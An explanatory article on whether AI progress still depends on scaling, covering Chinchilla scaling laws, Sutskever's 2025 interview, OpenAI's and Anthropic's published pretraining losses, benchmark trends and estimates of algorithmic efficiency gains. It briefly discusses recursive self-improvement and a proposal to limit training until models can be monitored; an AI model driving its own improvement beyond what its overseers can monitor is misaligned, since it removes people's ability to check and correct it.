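# Continual learning, data efficiency and self-improvement as sources of AI progress beyond scaling

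## What scaling means, and the claim that it is no longer enough

Scaling means improving an AI model by using more computing power, more data and more parameters with much the same method. From about 2020 it was the main strategy of the companies that build large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2025 several prominent researchers argued that larger training runs would no longer be enough, and that further progress would depend on new ideas. They usually meant one of three directions: models that go on learning after their release, models that learn more from less data, and AI systems that help to build better AI systems.

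### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input is text, cut into short pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next.

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed the model trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the finished model predicts text it has not seen. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

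Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so developers add reinforcement learning (RL) to train it to complete tasks correctly. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a program, a grader scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. The model can still use new information that a user puts in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but this doesn't change the weights.

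### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the size of a run. The best-known form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
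- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The constants A and a set how large it is and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, with B and b in the same roles.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) suggested using a tenfold budget increase mostly for size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained over 400 models to find the best split, and found that both should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4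 trillion tokens, using the same compute as an older model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

That works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule is only meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Companies often train a smaller model far past this ratio, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once people start using it.

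The constants first published with the law were wrong, and by enough to matter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the equation again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the paper had printed its constants with too much rounding. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the way Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla itself; the corrected ones imply about 20. The corrected law is

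L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The two exponents are nearly equal. When they are, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, as a derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) makes clear. So one can scale a run up by multiplying both N and D by ten, which multiplies compute by a hundred. Starting from a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size, the corrected law gives these values:

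| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^21 | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.173 | |
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.20 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.09 |
| 5.9 × 10^27 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.848 | 0.04 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before, because the part of the loss above E follows a power law. Only that part can shrink, and halving it takes about fifty times the compute, whatever the model's size. The older law from 2020 is also a power law. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives its exponent for compute as about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

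The lower rows are somewhat uncertain. The largest model in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters, so everything beyond that is extrapolation, and the standard error on E is 0.03, which is large compared with the 0.07 of reducible loss left in the third row. The form of the equation isn't settled either. A newer law in *Skaling* (2026) predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla law's error on one full set of training runs, though it did only slightly better on the most distant predictions.

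A bigger limitation is that nobody can tell from a loss of 1.85 what the model will be able to do. Researchers measure ability with benchmarks, and Epoch AI, a research group, combines 41 of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Models score higher for doing well on harder benchmarks, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

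### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company. He argued against relying on scaling in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* on 25 November 2025.

On his account, researchers from 2012 to 2020 tinkered on small machines, looking for interesting results. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, used more than 64. After scaling laws and GPT-3, from 2020 to 2025 (he allows some error in the years), companies could reliably build a better model by spending more on compute and text, while spending on research might produce nothing. He says they therefore all did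 the same thing, which left the field with more companies than ideas.

This account plausibly describes where the money went, but it is a little too simple. In 2022, in the middle of the supposed age of scaling, researchers found Chinchilla, a better training recipe for the same amount of compute. Sutskever himself cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as an advance that did not need the most compute.

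Sutskever expects the recipe to run out because text is finite. The last row of the table needs 140 trillion tokens. If a developer has only 14 trillion, the term B/D^b stops shrinking, and by the corrected law no model of any size would get below a loss of about 1.85. Developers can train a model on the same text again, but each repetition helps less, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) includes a version of the law for limited data that discounts repeated tokens. Companies have moved on to scaling RL. Sutskever thinks they may already spend more on it than on pretraining, though his source for this is what people say on Twitter, and he points out that each long attempt at a task uses a lot of compute and teaches the model rather little. He says a further hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but he does not believe it would transform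 everything. He therefore concludes that the field is returning to research, "just with big computers".

He calls generalization, the ability to carry what one has learned over to new situations, the most fundamental part of the argument. Models did very well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug could introduce a second one, then bring back the first when he complained. One explanation he offers is that RL makes models too single-minded. Another is that developers, wanting good scores at launch, design RL tasks that resemble the tests.

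Sutskever illustrates the second explanation with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would bet on the second student to have the better career. He says today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every programming problem ever set and then generate more.

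Patel asked what the second student did before those 100 hours. If the answer is eighteen years of general experience, pretraining might be the equivalent, and more of it might help. Sutskever replied that such students just have "it". He grants that evolution may account for human talent at seeing and moving, since our ancestors needed those skills for many millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people simply have a better way of learning.

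One ingredient may be what RL researchers call a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without waiting for the game to end. In the usual RL for language models, the model gets a score only after the whole attempt, which may run to hundreds of thousands of steps. With a good value function, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn right then not to start down that path. Sutskever suspects that emotions serve as a value function in people, and that this is how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone giving them scores. But he says that anything a value function makes possible is also possible without one, "just more slowly". A value function would make learning less wasteful, but it would not fix weak generalization.

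The human case is the strongest of the three examples, because it shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible. But it leaves open whether scaling could achieve it too, and Sutskever adds that human neurons may do more computing than people think. The bug story describes models of late 2025, and specific failures like that quickly become outdated. The two students illustrate the argument but don't prove it. Sutskever believes a principle is missing and has opinions about it, but he declined to share them.

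Patel also said that the transformer won out because people tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how a small company with limited compute and fifty ideas would know which of them was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI's $3 billion left it less far behind its rivals than it seemed, because they spend so much on running products. SSI has nevertheless sought more money and compute since then. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and a month earlier it had gained access to Nvidia's newest hardware, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

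Three days after the interview, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes this as walking back his comments. That seems slightly unfair, because he had already said in the interview that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference.

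Other leading researchers were less sure that anything was missing, or less willing to guess what it was. In remarks collected in *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic extrapolates from the pace of recent gains, John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, says it is hard to know what the field needs, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts about half of his company's effort into scaling.

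### Three claims that people confuse

"Scaling is over" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The claim that scaling is no longer enough can mean that scaling has stopped working, so that a developer who trains a larger model on more data gets no better result. Relevant evidence would include the companies' loss curves and benchmark scores that stay flat from one generation to the next. Small gains alone would not show this, because a run that costs a hundred times as much and lowers the loss by 0.04 may exactly match what the scaling law predicts.

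The claim can also mean that scaling works but costs too much. The table makes this plausible, but it omits what the improvement is worth. A small drop in loss might let a model do a profitable job it couldn't do before. Cheaper chips and better methods also lower the cost of reaching a given loss.

Sutskever's view, at least since his clarification, is that scaling works but cannot supply certain abilities. Neither a smooth loss curve nor a company with unlimited money refutes this. But the phrase "something important" is vague enough to fit almost any result. If a larger model acquires an ability that critics said it lacked, they can say they meant a different one. A fair test requires naming the ability beforehand, such as learning an unfamiliar job over several weeks and still knowing it a year later.

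The word "scaling" is also ambiguous. If a company invents a new way of training and then spends a fortune on it, Sutskever rightly says it is unclear whether that counts as scaling. But if every idea that uses a lot of compute counts, "scaling is enough" is true by definition and therefore uninformative. If scaling means using more resources with much the same method, the claim can at least be disputed.

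### The three proposed remedies

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how much a model learns from a given amount of data. Improving it would address both the shortage of text and the problem of the student who needs 10,000 hours. In the scaling law, better data efficiency means a smaller B or a larger b. If a new method let a model learn as much from one token as it now learns from ten, 14 trillion tokens would be as useful as the 140 trillion in the last row of the table.

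Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from new experience without losing old ones. A released model lacks this ability because its weights do not change. If it is given a company's entire manual on Monday, it cannot use the manual on Tuesday unless someone supplies it again. Training a model's weights on something new can also damage its existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutskever treats continual learning as central. He observes that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go, and he imagines a superintelligence that starts out like a brilliant 15-year-old and learns its profession on the job. In August 2026 Globes reported a rumour from unnamed experts that SSI's first model, which was still unreleased, updates its weights while it reads a document.

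In the interview, Patel carefully distinguishes data efficiency from continual learning, which are easily confused. A model might learn a skill from three examples and lose it when the conversation ends, while another might update its weights every night and still need a million examples of each new skill.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build its successor. It is meant to address the shortage of ideas and of people to try them out. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects the automation of AI research to fit a great deal of progress into a single year, though other researchers dispute this forecast. The loop does not require continual learning, which could have dramatic effects on its own. In the 2025 interview, Patel imagined copies of one model working in every job in the economy and pooling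 what they learned until the combined model could do all of those jobs, without any AI having improved any AI's code.

Recursive self-improvement is a bet that AI systems will find the missing abilities, such as better data efficiency and continual learning, sooner than people would. Sutskever lists two bottlenecks in research, having ideas and bringing them to life, and the second takes both engineering and compute. Automated researchers could supply plenty of ideas and engineering, but they would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

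## Whether larger training runs still bring gains

Companies usually keep their pretraining losses secret because competitors could use them to judge how good a company's methods are. In late 2026, two of the leading developers published theirs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies agree on loss levels they will not cross until they can monitor their models well enough (Pachocki, 2026). Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling law, responded with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thinks loss alone is a poor basis for such a limit. Both were writing about safety, but their figures are also the best public evidence on whether pretraining is still improving.

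### What the two companies measured

OpenAI tests each model on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the test set, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is the loss, also called the log-perplexity. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, the figure is 47%.

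The table lists some of the published losses. The last column gives available scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the figures come from a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The first two come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Date | Loss (company's own scale) | AECI |
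|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
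| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss numbers are much lower than OpenAI's, but they can't be compared directly because each company uses its own test data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, and a model that cuts text into shorter tokens makes more predictions, each of them easier. Even a slope of 0.02 a year may not represent the same improvement at both companies. Only the shapes of the curves can be compared, such as whether and when they bend.

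The change in tokens may also distort OpenAI's own series. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and an uncorrected chart would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

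### The bend in 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell very slowly for almost four years and then quickly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is roughly four to ten.

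Anthropic's curve bends much less. Its models' loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 with a loss of 0.250. Between Mythos Preview and the internal model of November 2026, it fell roughly twice as fast, at a rate of about 0.043 a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Anthropic presumably also had unreleased models ahead of its public ones in earlier years.

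Under a scaling law with fixed constants, a company that keeps the same method and multiplies its compute by the same factor every year gets a smaller gain each year. OpenAI's curve got steeper, so its compute must have jumped or its methods and data must have improved faster than before.

Both may have happened. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then used computers that it could have used earlier. gw treats this as the default explanation without claiming that it is definitely right. Anthropic's smoother curve fits this explanation well, since a company that never fell behind wouldn't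 need to catch up.

The bend may also be partly a measurement error, as Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

The catch-up account implies that the fast decline in loss should end soon, but Pachocki thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027. He also expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was already producing groundbreaking mathematics. At the 2026 rate of decline, OpenAI would reach 0.70 within about three months of its November model, so outsiders may soon be able to tell which view is right if OpenAI keeps publishing.

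### How much compute the runs used

Raschka rightly takes the OpenAI curve as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, but he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. 10^26 FLOP is less than twice what it would take to train a model with 700 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic later clarified that its figure includes RL. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable, the largest models and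 the ones of most interest here, to have used more.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in abilities over the past few years to algorithmic progress. He also forecasts that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run. But Kaplan's company, Anthropic, believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as co-founder Sam McCandlish said in remarks reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so other companies may need larger runs to get the same results.

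Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, for generating training data and for RL. A company might run thousands of experiments to find a method that makes its final run ten times cheaper. The final run would then look modest, even though the company needed a great deal of compute to make the model. Anthropic's figures therefore lend some support to the claim that larger training runs are no longer needed, but not to the claim that more compute is no longer needed.

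### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it misses much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the AECI. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also share a loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

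The AECI is Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with public ones. This matters little when comparing models from the same company. Epoch AI's own scores put GPT-4.5 at 137.2 and o3 at 146.8, with uncertainty ranges that don't overlap. The gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is less certain. Epoch AI scores the later model at 134.1, with a range of 129 to 139, so there may have been no real gain. The gain from 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet is clear on both indexes.

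The likely cause is RL. Developers measure loss on the pretrained model, before RL begins, so it doesn't reflect any gains from RL. RL taught o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which helps a great deal with mathematics and programming. Kaplan therefore describes loss as a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound. A model that predicts text very well should be fairly capable, but one that predicts it less well may be more capable after enough RL.

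GPT-4.5 is nevertheless better evidence for larger training runs than the comparison with o3 suggests. The more natural comparison is with GPT-4o, since neither was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 was larger, its loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored ten points higher. Some of those ten points may have come from other improvements to training, which OpenAI probably made in the nine months between the two releases. But a larger run still seems to have brought a substantial gain in early 2025, although RL had already brought a bigger one.

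### What the benchmark trends show

Epoch AI finds that the best available ECI score rose about 90% faster in the two years after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's time horizon measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Noisy data can easily seem to show an acceleration, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date, predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated this. The test covered the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

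A single straight line did poorly on the first three metrics. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual metrics, so the test gives good evidence of a speed-up but not of its exact rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent RL at such conditions. The other three metrics consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and RL is therefore easiest to apply. This is roughly what we would expect if RL mainly improves the kinds of task that developers train on. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to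 rule out an acceleration.

The timing also points to RL. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), split the ECI by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, the company that released o1. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. METR has examined the later acceleration, and many people attribute it to AI systems helping with research. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic got large-scale RL working later than OpenAI did.

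It is harder to explain why the ECI did not accelerate again when OpenAI's loss began to fall sharply in 2026. If better pretraining makes models more capable, faster pretraining progress should have shown up in the scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a possible explanation from a research note that METR researchers published in December. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work something out. Progress on the latter can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, and the balance between the two has shifted over time. The ECI could have kept a steady pace in 2026 because pretraining progress sped up while gains from longer reasoning slowed down. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it publishes such notes with less review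 than its reports.

### Reinforcement learning as a second form of scaling

Developers can use more compute for RL by having the model attempt more tasks during training, and for reasoning by letting it write more tokens before it answers. Both methods became common within the same few months of 2024, so Epoch AI cannot say how much each contributed to the acceleration.

Most companies don't publish how their RL gains grow with compute, so public evidence is thin. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it designed the RL for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to give steady log-linear gains over many thousands of training steps. With log-linear gains, the score rises by the same amount each time the number of steps is multiplied by the same factor. If going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds ten points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds ten more. This makes progress predictable, but each additional ten points takes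 ten times as many steps as the last. A test score also can't rise above 100%, so the pattern must eventually end on any one benchmark.

RL gains may have come so quickly because companies started with very little RL. When RL is 1% of the training budget, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the budget, but once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase adds nine times the cost of pretraining. If Sutskever is right that companies may already spend more on RL than on pretraining, they can no longer increase it tenfold at little cost.

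Whether this evidence supports or undercuts the claim that scaling is no longer enough depends partly on when one assesses it. When Sutskever gave his interview in November 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss had hardly moved in almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5, and most of the progress had come from a new method. Someone who had insisted in 2023 that bigger pretraining runs were all anyone needed would have missed reasoning models. If scaling means adding resources while keeping much the same method, then o1 was a research advance and supports Sutskever's claim.

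But companies then scaled the new method. o3 came out four months after o1 with practically the same loss and scored 6.5 points higher. The gain seems to come from scaling the same method, though OpenAI may have changed the method as well. Then pretraining, which was supposed to be running out of gains, improved faster at OpenAI than at any time since GPT-3.5. If gw is right, the flat years showed only that one company had trouble scaling. They were never good evidence that scaling had stopped working, and by the end of 2026 that claim is very hard to defend.

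These trends do little to challenge Sutskever's own version of the claim, that scaling works but leaves out something important. He worried that models do well on the kinds of problem they practise and much less well on others. The ECI and the mathematics index can't settle this, because they consist largely of problems that developers train for. WeirdML is a better test, and the lack of acceleration in its scores is slight evidence for his view. Several more years of scores on tasks that no developer has targeted would be much better evidence than another record on the ECI.

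## How much past progress came from compute, data and algorithms

Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. Testing this requires measuring better methods and bigger training runs in the same unit. Researchers usually use the compute multiplier, which is how many times less compute a new method or dataset needs to match an old one. Most count better data as algorithmic progress, so their estimates don't separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms.

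### How to estimate a compute multiplier

Suppose a developer trains several models of increasing size with an old recipe, does the same with a new recipe, and gives all of them one test. With invented numbers, the compute needed to reach three scores might look like this:

| Test score | Old recipe (FLOP) | New recipe (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^19 | 2 |
| 50 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^20 | 5 |
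| 60 | 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 | 12.5 |

At a score of 50, the new recipe has a multiplier of 5. If the recipes are two years apart, that is a gain of √5, or about 2.2 times a year. But for the same two recipes, the gain is only 1.4 times a year at a score of 40, and 3.5 times at 60. A single yearly rate is enough to describe the gain only if the multiplier is the same at every scale.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) calls algorithms "scale-dependent" if their benefit grows with training compute. Its example, also with invented numbers, is mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. This design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

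Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the choice of test. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the coding company's own recipe with open-weight rivals on three kinds of unseen text. Its efficiency multiplier over DeepSeek V4 Pro is largest on mathematical reasoning, at 127, compared with 48 on private code and 45 on research papers. Over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the multiplier is smallest on mathematical reasoning, at 15, compared with 47 on private code and 35 on research papers.

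### Estimates from published models

Outsiders can rarely retrain a company's old models, so most estimates rely on public records of what companies trained, when, and how well it performed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the Chinchilla scaling law and replaced the number of parameters, N, with an effective number that grows every year:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y0))

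"Algorithmic progress in language models" represents better algorithms by multiplying a model's parameter count by e^(g(Y − Y0)), where Y is the year of the model, Y0 is a reference year and g is the yearly rate of improvement. It treats training tokens the same way, with a separate rate. If g were 0.5, a model with 1 billion parameters would perform like a 2.7-billion-parameter model from two years earlier. The paper fitted this formula to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. A later recalculation put the 95% interval for that yearly reduction at 1.5 to 64 times.

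Developers with the best methods often have the most compute as well, but the equation treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled, so the fit can attribute gains from one to the other. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, concedes in his review of the literature, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), that the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. He credits the objection to Parker Whitfill.

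*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, of which Ho is also first author, partly avoids this problem by comparing models that share a recipe. It relates a model's capability score C to its training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe, including its data. Ho et al. estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Models of the same generation share a recipe, so differences between their scores should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.39 to the score. That is somewhat more than a third of the gap between GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and GPT-5, which scores 2.65.

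Once k is fixed, b can be calculated for every other model. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

These numbers also give a rough split of past progress. The leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year. Better methods and data account for 0.30 of that, which leaves 0.25 for compute. That implies training compute grew by a factor of about 4.4 a year, which fits the actual growth of four- to fivefold.

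Methods and data therefore account for slightly more of the progress than compute, but the split depends heavily on k. Estimating k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12. If compute adds that little, better recipes must explain more of the progress, and the estimated annual gain rises from sixfold to 20-fold. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold annual gain. Across the three families, the annual gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 50 times, and the share of progress due to methods and data could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths. The calculation also assumes that new recipes raise b and leave k unchanged, so that the multiplier is the same at every scale. There was too little data to check this assumption.

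### Catching up with an existing model

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a much higher figure, but it measures how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls once some model has already reached it.

Scher set a threshold at every five points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a straight line to their compute over time on a logarithmic scale. The lines showed the compute needed to reach a threshold falling by a factor of between about 2 and about 30,000 a year, with a median of 16. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds Scher trusted most was 57, which he rounded to the 60 in the title. After considering other evidence, he estimated a factor of 20 a year, with an 80%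 interval from 2 to 200.

As a check, he compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. The reduction in compute alone is equivalent to about 40-fold per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and costs more to run, so Alibaba had partly replaced training compute with compute used for each answer.

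Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, gives companies behind the frontier an advantage, because a company at the frontier has no better model to copy. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute, though such estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the sixfold estimate, objected that Scher's result was largely due to a few inefficient models. Many people believe that the developers of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, so almost any competent model released later would look like dramatic progress. Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah agreed that his claim had been wrong, but he still thought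 the drop in the average was large, since only one of the removed models was really influential.

Odd pairs of models can produce absurd slopes. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Ho points out that, annualized, this is a 5^12-fold gain in compute efficiency, or more than 200 million-fold. Shah preferred the median because it is much less sensitive to such cases.

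His other objections are stronger. Developers train newer models more directly for the kinds of test in the index, and more of the newer models reason before answering. Both make the reduction in training compute look larger than it is. Even so, Shah thought threefold a year was too low an estimate for catching up with existing models. He forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall roughly thirteenfold over the next year. Scher forecast a twentyfold fall, a small difference given how uncertain both were.

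*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates progress in the cost of running models at about three times a year. This is close to the 2024 estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the 2024 estimate is about training.

Ho's own best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, including gains from RL and other training after pretraining, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. He finds this suspiciously high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so tenfold annual gains would make DeepSeek-V3's recipe about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, and the two designs don't look different enough for that. He suggests that better data accounts for much of the gain, and that a few older inventions became more valuable as companies scaled up.

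### An experiment on data and model design

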